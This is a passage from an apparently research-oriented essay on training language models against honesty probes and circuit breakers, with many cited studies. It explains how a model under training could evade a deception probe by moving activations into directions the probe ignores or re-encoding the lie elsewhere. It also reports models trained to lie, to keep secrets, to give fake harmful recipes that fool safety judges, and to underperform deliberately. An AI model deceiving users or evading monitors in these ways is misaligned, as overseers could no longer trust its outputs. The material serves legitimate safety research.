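The toy example stipulates that the probe reads the wrong entry, but probes can also do this for an ordinary statistical reason. Suppose honest and dishonest texts differ by 2 on average in each of two entries. Among texts of the same kind, the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 9, perhaps because the second also varies with the topic. The second entry is then a noisier indicator of honesty, so the best linear detector gives it only a ninth of the first entry's weight. The model may still rely on both entries equally.

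Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this gap exists in real models. They compared directions of the form

(Σ + cI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ is a matrix recording how much activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When c is small, the direction favours entries that separate the classes cleanly. When c is very large, it is simply the difference between the averages. In the example above, the first entry gets nine times the weight of the second at c = 0, twice the weight at c = 7, and nearly equal weight at very large c.

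They used each direction both as a probe and for steering, on three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering nearly always has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In all three models, the direction that best detected truthfulness was not the one that best changed it, and the same was true for sentiment. Steering worked better with directions closer to the plain difference between the averages. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

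This is direct evidence that an accurate probe's direction can differ from the one that changes behaviour most effectively. It doesn't show that training against such a probe would fail, because steering adds a vector to a fixed model while training changes the model. The truthfulness data are true and false answers to trivia-like questions, so they also don't test whether the model believed what it asserted.

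Similar work on 50 other concepts helps explain the gap. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured each direction's capacity, which is how strongly a model's output changes when its activations move slightly in that direction. In four models, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. An activation can therefore move a long way in most directions with almost no effect on the output. Linear probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, but the direction between class averages had 26% more than the probes.

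If a probe's direction w lies partly among these inert directions, training can lower the score by moving the activations along them, which hardly changes the model's output. As a partial remedy, Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, which improved steering by between 17% and 118% depending on the model and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. A developer training against a probe could apply the same restriction, although Shafran and Geva tested it only for steering. They also found that the effective directions change with the context, so a direction that controls a concept in one conversation may do little in another, or even suppress the concept.

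### Orthogonality is a single constraint too

The argument so far favours RR, but a critic can use much of it against RR. For each activation, the rerouting loss imposes one equation, h · h_orig = 0. If we add a third entry to the toy example, the original activation becomes (3, 4, 0). The activation (0, 0, 5) is orthogonal to it, so the loss is zero. If the later layers learned to read the third entry the way they used to read the second, the model would lie as before.

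Even the rerouting to (4, −3) loses no information. It rotates every activation by a right angle, turning (x, y) into (y, −x), and a later layer could undo this exactly. RR could therefore in principle bring its loss to zero while keeping everything the model needs for the harmful answer in a different format.

*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that the rerouting loss does not separate the new harmful states from harmless ones or bring the new harmful states close to each other. Bringing them together matters because a model needs different internal states to write different answers. If every harmful request led to the same state, the later layers could not distinguish a bomb recipe from a phishing email, and the model could only give the same reply to every harmful request, such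 as a refusal.

Their own loss adds both conditions by pulling the new harmful states towards their average and pushing harmless states away from it. They combined this loss with a form of adversarial training and report that embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 29% for earlier defences of this type. This suggests that orthogonality alone had left a weakness that attackers could exploit, though the adversarial training may account for part of the improvement.

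In practice, RR seems to do more than rotate activations. A rotation would preserve their lengths, but Zou and colleagues observed that the lengths often rise dramatically once the circuit breaker takes effect, even though the loss does not reward this. The later layers then receive activations unlike those they normally process, which is consistent with the meaningless text that rerouted models often produce.

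The set-up also leaves little room for relearning. The adapters stop at layer 20, so the last eleven of the 32 layers keep their original weights and cannot learn a new format during this training. These layers now receive a state orthogonal to the one they previously converted into harmful text.

### What the training rewards

A more general reason why RR does not lead to relearning is that its loss does not reward harmful text. The rerouting term reaches its minimum once the activations are orthogonal, and the retain term covers only harmless text and refusals. A change to the later layers that restored the harmful answer would not lower the loss, so training does not push the model toward it.

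Honesty training would often take place under different conditions. A model may learn from raters who prefer a reassuring falsehood to an unwelcome truth, or from a task on which it scores better by hiding a mistake. The task reward then favours successful deception while the probe penalty discourages detectable deception, so the total loss is lowest if the model deceives without triggering the probe.

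Model A from the toy example shows how this can change the outcome. Without a task reward, the penalty removed the lie because training lowered z, the shared cause of both entries. Suppose we add a reward of r times the second entry, so that training lowers pz − rqz, and q can change too. With starting weights p = 3 and q = 4, the penalty initially pushes z down with a force of 3 and the reward pushes it up with a force of 4r. At r = 0.25, z still falls to zero and the lie disappears. With the same probe and starting weights but r = 1, z rises while p falls until the probe's score is zero, and the model lies more strongly than before.

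Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, deliberately built this conflict into an experiment. They used a probe to help simulated raters label answers. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie it missed was worth 2. They acknowledge that this "does not remove the incentive to lie", since an undetected lie still scores highest.

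Some arithmetic shows what a good detector does under this scheme. If the detector has a true positive rate of t, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

per lie on average. This is more than the 1 it would earn for the truth only if t is below a third. At a TPR of 90%, careless lying earns −0.7, so training should discourage it strongly. But a model that tells only the kinds of lie the detector misses earns 2 every time, however rare those kinds are. A better detector leaves fewer such lies to find, without making them any less profitable.

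Cundy and Gleave's detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore lower its score only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations as in the toy example. This prevents the kind of evasion that most worries critics of probe penalties, but training still rewards other ways of lowering the score.

Nanda's point about the path of least resistance, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, is also about incentives. He writes that if the model could do well in a way the developer approves of, the intervention "only needs to be more robust than that alternative is dispreferred". In the toy example, r measures how much the alternative is dispreferred. A weak penalty is enough when lying scores only slightly better than honesty, but even a strong one may fail when lying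 scores much better.

Nanda therefore expects these techniques to work best for shaping how a model generalises, where several ways of behaving fit the training data about equally well. One of his examples is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. If he is right, developers training for honesty should look at the task reward as well as the probe. If raters can check the facts and reward an admission of failure almost as well as a success, the model loses little reward by being honest. Lying may earn a high reward where raters can't check the facts, which is also where developers most want a detector.

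### Whether training would find the undetected lies

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 post, argues that using a probe's score as a reward in RL is much safer than passing gradients through the probe, because RL selects among answers the model already gives and can reinforce an undetected lie only if the model produces one. If a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 as bad, very few of the rest are bad answers that the probe missed, so nearly all the answers that training reinforces are good. When gradients pass through the probe, the post predicts that training will slightly rotate one representation, since this is much easier than rebuilding a complicated behaviour spread across the whole model.

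The argument about RL is sound for the first updates if undetected lies receive no more reward than honest answers. Suppose half of the 32 answers are lies and the probe has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. On average, the probe leaves 14.4 honest answers and 1.6 lies unflagged. If each unflagged answer received the same reward, the honest ones would receive nine times as much in total as the lies.

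With rewards like those of Cundy and Gleave, undetected lies score higher than honest answers. If each round of training doubled the ratio of undetected lies to honest answers, the lies would be the majority after four rounds. This could happen only if the undetected lies share something the model can learn to repeat, such as a style of wording. If the probe misses lies at random, no way of lying escapes it more often than any other, so training has no particular way of lying to reinforce. A developer would therefore need to know what kinds of lie the probe misses as well as how many. The post adds that its reasoning would probably fail against a superintelligent model actively working out how to subvert the probe.

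### An outside attacker and the training process

RR and probe penalties also differ in who or what might get around them. Once RR training ends, the model's weights are fixed, and an attacker looks for a prompt, a conversation or a set of input embeddings that still produces harmful text. Schwinn and Geisler showed that this can work well, but their attack did not change the model's weights, and a developer could respond by training the model again.

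With a probe penalty, the search for ways to evade the probe happens during training and can change every trainable weight. If gradients pass through the probe, each update also uses exact information about how to lower the probe's score. No outside attacker has this much control over a model, but an attacker wants harmful text and will try any route to it. Gradient descent only lowers the loss, so it evades the probe when that lowers the loss more easily than honesty does, and otherwise may not evade it at all.

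LAT keeps these roles separate because its search for ways to make the model misbehave changes only the perturbations, while the weights are trained only toward the behavior the developer wants. A probe penalty trains the same weights that produce the activations the probe reads, so training can change the evidence of honesty as well as the honesty itself. Success against jailbreaks is weak evidence about how training with a probe penalty would turn out, since jailbreak tests don't change the weights.

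Zou and colleagues ran one experiment comparing probes with RR directly. They trained their monitors for harmful content on the same circuit breaker and retain sets as RR. One kind was a linear probe, and the other was a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that the probes blocked about as many harmless requests as the RR model refused.

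The table gives average attack success over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack. These are half of the conditions in the main evaluation, so the averages for RR differ slightly from the ones given earlier.

| | No added defence | Linear probe | MLP probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The figure for the linear probe on Mistral-7B may be slightly too high, since the five results Zou and colleagues list for it average 17.2%. On that model, the MLP probe did better than RR against human-written jailbreaks (5.2% succeeded against the probe and 6.8% against RR) and embedding attacks (13.0% and 15.7%). RR did better in all the other comparisons.

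A simple detector thus gave much of the protection of RR without changing the model. The activations must contain a fairly reliable sign of harmful content, at least when no attacker is trying to suppress it. But Zou and colleagues point out that the attackers did not know about the probes and did not try to evade them. They call this a weaker test than the one RR faced and add that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily.

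The experiment also used the probes only as measurements. Flagged answers never led to changes in the model's weights, so the model could not adapt to the probes. Zou and colleagues did not test using the same scores as a penalty during training. Their result supports using probes as monitors, which is the use that many opponents of training on probes want to protect.

### Bad in proportion to how shallow the probe is

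A defender of training on probes can accept the distinction between target and measurement and still reject a general ban. On this view, such training is bad in proportion to how superficially the probe tracks the relevant feature. A shallow honesty probe might detect an evasive tone that happened to be common among the lies in its training data. A model can drop that tone and keep lying just as effectively. A deeper probe might detect the difference between what the model represents as true and what it is about to assert. That difference could be much harder to hide, because the model may need to keep track of it to deceive anyone consistently.

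*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* expresses a similar idea as a ratio between the two effects in Yudkowsky's warning, real improvement and loss of detectability. The post argues that this ratio differs greatly between methods. In a comment below it, the author ranks four of them from worst to best:

1. passing gradients through the probe;
2. using the probe's score as a reward in RL;
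3. doing the same with a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model;
4. building a model whose beliefs and values learn separately, as Byrnes proposes.

This ranking covers how the score is used in training. That choice is separate from what the probe measures, which is the subject of the argument about shallowness, so a developer could combine a deep probe with one of the safer methods.

The proportional view is more useful than a flat prohibition because researchers can partly test a probe's depth before training on it. If steering along w barely changes how often a model lies, w probably isn't part of what produces the lies. Results from Sadeghi and Becker and from Shafran and Geva suggest that ordinary probes would often do worse on this test than their detection accuracy implies, and that choosing the direction differently could help.

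But a test on the original model cannot establish how well the probe will work after training, because training may change which features the model uses. Suppose a probe in the three-entry example reads the second entry, on which the lie depends. Its penalty would move (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0) and stop the lie. If the task keeps rewarding deception, the earlier layers could then learn to write to the third entry and the later layers to read it. The representation would become (3, 0, 5), which the probe would score as zero even though the model was lying again. Evading this deep probe takes coordinated changes in two parts of the model, whereas evading a shallow one takes a small change in one part. That difference may be enough to make honesty the easier solution when lying is rewarded only slightly more, but a larger reward for lying would require a probe that is correspondingly harder to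 evade.

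## Can dishonesty be specified as clearly as harmful content?

To train a behaviour out of a model, a developer needs examples of it and a way to check whether it has gone. For harmful content, the text mostly provides both. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous regardless of who writes it or what they believe. Zou and colleagues could therefore collect harmful answers for training and judge success from the outputs. Some cases are disputable, such as a chemistry lesson that covers half of the steps, but careful readers will usually agree.

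Whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and whether they are asserting it. For example, if a bridge has a cracked support, someone who says "The bridge is safe" is lying only if they believe it is unsafe and mean the sentence as an assertion.

- An engineer who has seen the crack says it to a driver. This is a lie.
- An engineer who has read only last year's inspection report says it. This is an honest mistake.
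- An actor says it in a play. The actor isn't asserting anything.
- A journalist puts it in quotation marks to report what the engineer said. The journalist's report is true.

The surrounding text would usually identify the play and the quotation. But the lie and the mistake could have identical context, because they differ only in what the engineer believes. A true sentence can also be a lie. If the first engineer had mixed up two bridges and the crack was in the other one, she would have told the driver the truth while believing it false. A collection of false sentences can therefore include honest mistakes, and it would leave out lies like hers.

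### Finding out what a model believes

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the main obstacle to better deception detectors is a shortage of examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They compare the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical could provide more evidence. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing its prompt, but few test sets for deception include them.

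The prompts that researchers use to make models deceive create two further problems. Many set up a fictional scenario, which makes it unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts what the model says elsewhere may be sincere.

The usual remedy is to ask the model the same question under a neutral prompt and treat its answer as its belief. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) did this with trivia questions and kept only those the model answered correctly. They concede that some of their role-play prompts may still have made the model adopt a false belief.

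Lies that come from training are harder to verify. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to keep secrets or hide abilities, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained their own models, including one meant to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing it. This model used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. Among the models trained to keep this kind of secret, those built on the newer of two base models acted on the hidden belief in 78% of test cases outside their training data.

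This check is clever, but the researchers acknowledge that it is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie. Such test sets can therefore contain only lies that someone knows how to detect in at least one setting.

### What honesty probes learn from

Nobody can label a model's beliefs directly, so researchers train honesty probes on proxies. Some use simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. Others use text that follows an instruction to be honest or dishonest, or role-played scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive.

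The best-known probes come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Their main design uses two prompts. One tells the model to "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". After each prompt, the researchers supply the same statement as the model's reply, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They then fit a linear probe to predict from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. Because the words are identical in both classes, the probe has to use some trace that the instruction left in the activations. The researchers hope that this trace is an intention to deceive.

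"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" tested its probe on deception such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe used as an alarm also needs a threshold. Cooney and colleagues cite the original result as a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%, but they could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the method called for the average score of each response. When they corrected this, the TPR fell to 73.2%. The correction did not change the AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

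The same probe design did much worse on other kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied it to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten data sets. On one that pressures models to contradict facts they know, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. They also note that such probes flagged innocent fiction and role-play in earlier work.

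Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes in different ways. The wording of the two prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each data set after seeing the results gave 0.797, a ceiling that a developer could not count on reaching. Probes trained on part of the test data itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained a clear sign of each kind of deception, but no single probe found them all.

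*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on lies told where the usual expectation of honesty is reversed. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. Circuit breakers also worked best against the kinds of harm they were trained on. However, a developer can list those kinds of harm by reading texts, whereas many kinds of lie look like ordinary answers.

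The results were even worse on lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues refitted the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to each of 13 models they had trained to lie. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but classifying them by the threshold was barely better than chance. Training was probably not the only cause, because the probe also did badly when the researchers only prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender.

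### A stress test on role-play and spurious correlations

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (September 2026) looked more closely at what these probes measure. They had three language models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character answered about 100 yes-or-no questions in short sentences, and the models answered the same questions as ordinary assistants. After filtering by a language model and by hand, 8,916 responses remained.

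The researchers define a lie relative to what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model that plays a conspiracy theorist and denies the Moon landing is lying. Smith and colleagues would call the same case ambiguous, because the model may only be acting. Two careful teams could put the same response in opposite training sets, which would rarely happen with instructions for making a weapon.

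The first test left each answer under the prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass this test without detecting lies at all, because every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt. In the second test, the researchers placed both answers under the character prompt. They also built three data sets in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it:

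- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11], so only the wrong answer obeys the instruction.

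The study covers eight earlier probes, plus a version of one of them that the researchers adapted to chat. The table gives their AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. A high value means the probe ranks true answers as more truthful than false ones, and a value near 0 means it ranks them almost entirely the wrong way round.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
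|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructed honesty, earlier design | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructed honesty, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
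| Answers to "Did you lie?", Cooney and colleagues | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt, Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe, von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

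Most of the earlier probes did reasonably well with separate prompts, but several did far worse with the shared one. Only the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" passed the compliance test, and it tended to rank answers backwards on other tests. In the training data for these probes, honest answers were probably also obedient ones, so the probes learned to detect obedience.

The shared-prompt test is relevant to RL, which typically compares several answers to the same prompt. The test may still seem artificial, since a model playing a flat-earther would rarely say that the Earth is round. In RL, a probe that responds to the prompt gives all the answers similar scores, so it provides little useful reward. A probe that responds to obedience could do worse, because it would reward lying when the prompt told the model to lie.

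The new probe learned from simple facts and from questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. The researchers say its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed its training data to remove those confusions. Its score under the shared character prompt is more informative, and stayed above 0.9 on all three models. This suggests that better data can fix part of the problem, but other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 under the shared prompt. All the tests used single exchanges and models with at most 70 billion parameters.

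### Probes without reliable labels

These experiments use questions whose answers people know. When raters can't check the answer, the labels become unreliable. Researchers can instead fit probes without labels, or fit them on easy questions and hope that they also work on hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a March post on Anthropic's alignment blog.

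One of the methods, CCS, appends "yes" and "no" to a question about whether a claim is true and records the activations for each version. It then searches for a direction along which the two versions get opposite and confident scores. Truth has this property, because if "yes" is correct then "no" is not, but many other features have it too. For example, if "yes" endorses a left-wing claim and "no" rejects it, a direction for political leaning fits just as well.

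On a set of political claims, most of the methods found political leaning instead of truth, although the prompt was clearly about truth. On a set of online comments, they found toxicity rather than the property the researchers wanted. Performance on mathematics problems also fell when the researchers added features unrelated to correctness, such as sycophantic wording or unusual punctuation.

The methods also had trouble with rare failures. In one task, they had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The unsupervised methods did poorly even when half of the training examples were malicious, partly because they picked up features such as answer length. They often did worse when 99% or all of the examples were safe. Lies are probably rare in a well-behaved model's output, so a developer could face the same imbalance. Many methods were also at least as confident about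 contested political values as about mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes, and combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones. These sometimes helped, but no technique did well on all the challenges. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to test against. If a probe had learned to detect political leaning instead of dishonesty, training against it could change a model's politics without making it more honest.

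### Rerouting deception itself

A model needs to represent deception for many honest purposes. It has to recognise that a sender is trying to mislead in order to warn a user about a fraudulent email, and it needs the same ability to follow a novel with an unreliable narrator or explain how a politician lied. Finding the model's representation of deception and applying RR to it directly might avoid the labelling problem and reduce lying, but it might also remove this ability and make the model much easier to fool.

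Suppose a developer trains a model with RR, putting lies in the circuit breaker set and stories in the retain set, and the model has the same activation when it lies to a user as when it writes dialogue for a swindler. The rerouting loss pushes that activation away from its original direction, while the retain loss holds it in place. Training can satisfy both losses only if the model's activations already distinguish somewhere between its own assertions and words it attributes to others. If the developer leaves stories out of the retain set, the losses no longer conflict, but the developer may not notice the damage to the model's fiction.

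There is some evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their refusal of it, which is the separation a developer would want. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took a harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the user's request, and a refusal direction from activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which has a few formatting tokens after the request. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions averaged only about 0.1.

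Steering along either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers also fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed.

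Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the components that turn recognition into refusal. In three models, he found an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that helps trigger refusal, and later heads that strengthen the signal. Disabling the trigger head in one of these models weakened some of the later signals, but the model still refused all 30 test prompts. Disabling 26 heads together reduced the refusals to 18. Recognition and refusal thus appear to be separate steps, but no single component controls refusal.

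If deception had a similar structure, a developer could target the decision to deceive without impairing the model's ability to recognize deception. Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes trained on pairs of instructions capture deceptive intent, but the false alarms on fiction and the failures on the compliance test suggest that existing probes don't isolate that intent well.

### Harmless answers that are also dishonest

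Harmlessness and honesty can also conflict. A model asked for a bomb recipe might refuse, give a real recipe, or give a convincing fake, which prevents harm by deceiving the user. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between these three responses, with balanced arguments for each. Many preferred the fake to a refusal, though others, including GPT-5, almost never chose it. The paper found no clear explanation, since neither reasoning nor a general tendency to lie predicted which models would choose the fake.

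They then instructed models to produce fakes, and found that more capable models produced more convincing ones. One model gave instructions for a synthesis involving two chemicals that don't exist. All of the automated judges tested, including HarmBench's, scored the fakes as successful jailbreaks.

A model that switches from real recipes to fake ones becomes less harmful but also less honest. A test of whether the recipes work would show the drop in harm but not the dishonesty. The automated judges made a different mistake by rating the fake recipes as harmful. This also qualifies the claim that people can recognise harmful content from the text. They can usually recognise an attempt to help with something dangerous, but it may take an expert to tell whether the help is real.

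Probes did better than the judges. Panfilov and colleagues used the probe design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on three models of about 32 billion parameters. The probes flagged 99.6% to 100% of the fakes and 0.5% to 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests. The fakes and the ordinary answers also differ in topic and in whether the prompt told the model to deceive, so these results alone don't show that the probes detect lying.

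A second test used school mathematics problems, which have checkable answers, rewritten around harmful topics. The researchers chose problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, then told it to answer harmful requests deceptively. Some of its answers were still correct and others were wrong. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the probes separated the correct answers from the wrong ones. This score combines the share of deceptive answers that a probe flags with the share of its flags that are right. It ranged from 73% to 96% on the three large models and was 8% on the smallest model tested.

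Adding the probe's direction to one model's activations, or subtracting it, moved the share of deliberately wrong answers between 5% and 96%, so in that model the direction could be used to change the behaviour as well as detect it. The detection results should be treated with caution, because the probe's score was averaged over the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. GPT-5 did about as well as the probes by reading the text alone, probably because the models often wrote out their plan to deceive. The probes gave no useful signal in models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing.

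### Where the context fixes the truth

Determining what the model believes is less of a problem when the prompt states the relevant fact. If a shop's system prompt lists an item as out of stock and the model tells a customer that it is available, a developer can label the reply as false without theorising about what the model learned in training. The developer still has to assume that the model took in the prompt, but this is far easier to defend than most claims about hidden beliefs. Cundy and Gleave labelled their DolusChat data in this way. A developer can similarly check an agent's claims about its own work, such as having run a test, if there is a log.

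*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a very simple case. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. RL rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Gemma 2 9B learned to deceive the rival in every test trial. There is no dispute about which answers were false, because the prompt states the bit.

Jayabahu first fitted a probe for the true bit using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC at the last layer was 0.006. This does not establish that the model had learned to hide the truth, because the probe may have found the answer that the task requires instead of the true bit. The two are always the same with an ally, so the training labels cannot distinguish them. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe for the required answer would rank the true bits backwards.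 A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, though part of the gain may come from its having about twice as many examples, including labelled rival conversations.

The same paper shows a risk in refitting probes. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different prompts without changing its weights, and refitted a probe for each prompt using only trials with allies. On one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 on trials with rivals, while a frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes scored perfectly on trials with allies. A developer who refits an honesty probe using only honest examples could therefore make a good probe misleading, and testing it on more honest examples would not reveal the problem.

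Clean labels let a developer build the right training set, but the developer still has to include cases where the honest response differs from the obedient one. The DolusChat probe had clean labels but scored 0.032 on the compliance test. It is also unclear how well training on such cases generalizes to lies that nobody can check. In Jayabahu's experiment, the successful probe may only have found a copy of the bit from the prompt. When the model had to work out the bit itself, none of the training methods or prompts he tried made it deceive reliably, so this harder case remains untested.

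## Have models trained with honesty signals become more honest?

Some models trained with honesty signals have become more honest, but the same procedure has also produced models that lied in nearly every answer. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the main ones on this question, the outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, which training algorithm they used, and how much training could change the model.

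Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to Cundy and Gleave, Papadatos and Freedman reduced it in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) by adding a linear probe for sycophancy to a best-of-N method, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers. This earlier result is encouraging, but it is indirect evidence about honesty because agreeing with a user is a lie only if the model believes the user is wrong.

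### A lie detector in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave study a way to label a model's answers when a developer can afford careful checks on only some of them. Cheaper raters label the rest, and they may prefer a lie they don't notice to an unwelcome truth. In Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), a detector checks every answer and careful raters review the ones it flags. Cundy and Gleave think it is generally unwise to optimise against a monitor, but they expect developers to adopt something like SOLiD to save money.

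Their data set, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples generated by three commercial language models. Each contains a system prompt that lists several facts, a question that touches on at least one of them, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a faulty filter has led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, while the deceptive one denies that anything happened and mentions the app's growing usage.

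The detector is a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression, that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the answer. Its AUROC was 0.993. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 5% of the data, trained the model on 90%, and kept the remaining 5% for the final test. They could move the probe's threshold to set the true positive rate anywhere from about 35% to nearly 100%, and so imitate weaker and stronger detectors with a single probe.

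They simulated the raters with the rewards described earlier: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. These rewards determine how often the raters choose the lie from a pair:

P(lie chosen) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)).

For an undetected lie this is e² / (e² + e), or about 73%. For a detected lie it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e), or about 12%. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match their formula. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026), a follow-up that Cundy and Gleave co-wrote, gives 12%.

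Training began with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which produced a reference model. Cundy and Gleave then compared two algorithms:

- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model trained on the labelled pairs, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains the model directly on the labelled pairs to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, so the model never writes answers of its own during training.

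The detector affected only the labels and read the original model's activations, so training could lower the detector's score only by changing the text.

### Results with the two algorithms

Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B lied in about 22% of its answers on DolusChat. A manual check confirmed that these answers were deceptive. In many cases, the prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie, or the lie was very innocuous. The table compares this rate with three of the trained models, which Cundy and Gleave examined on 100 prompts each.

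| Training | Detector's TPR during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
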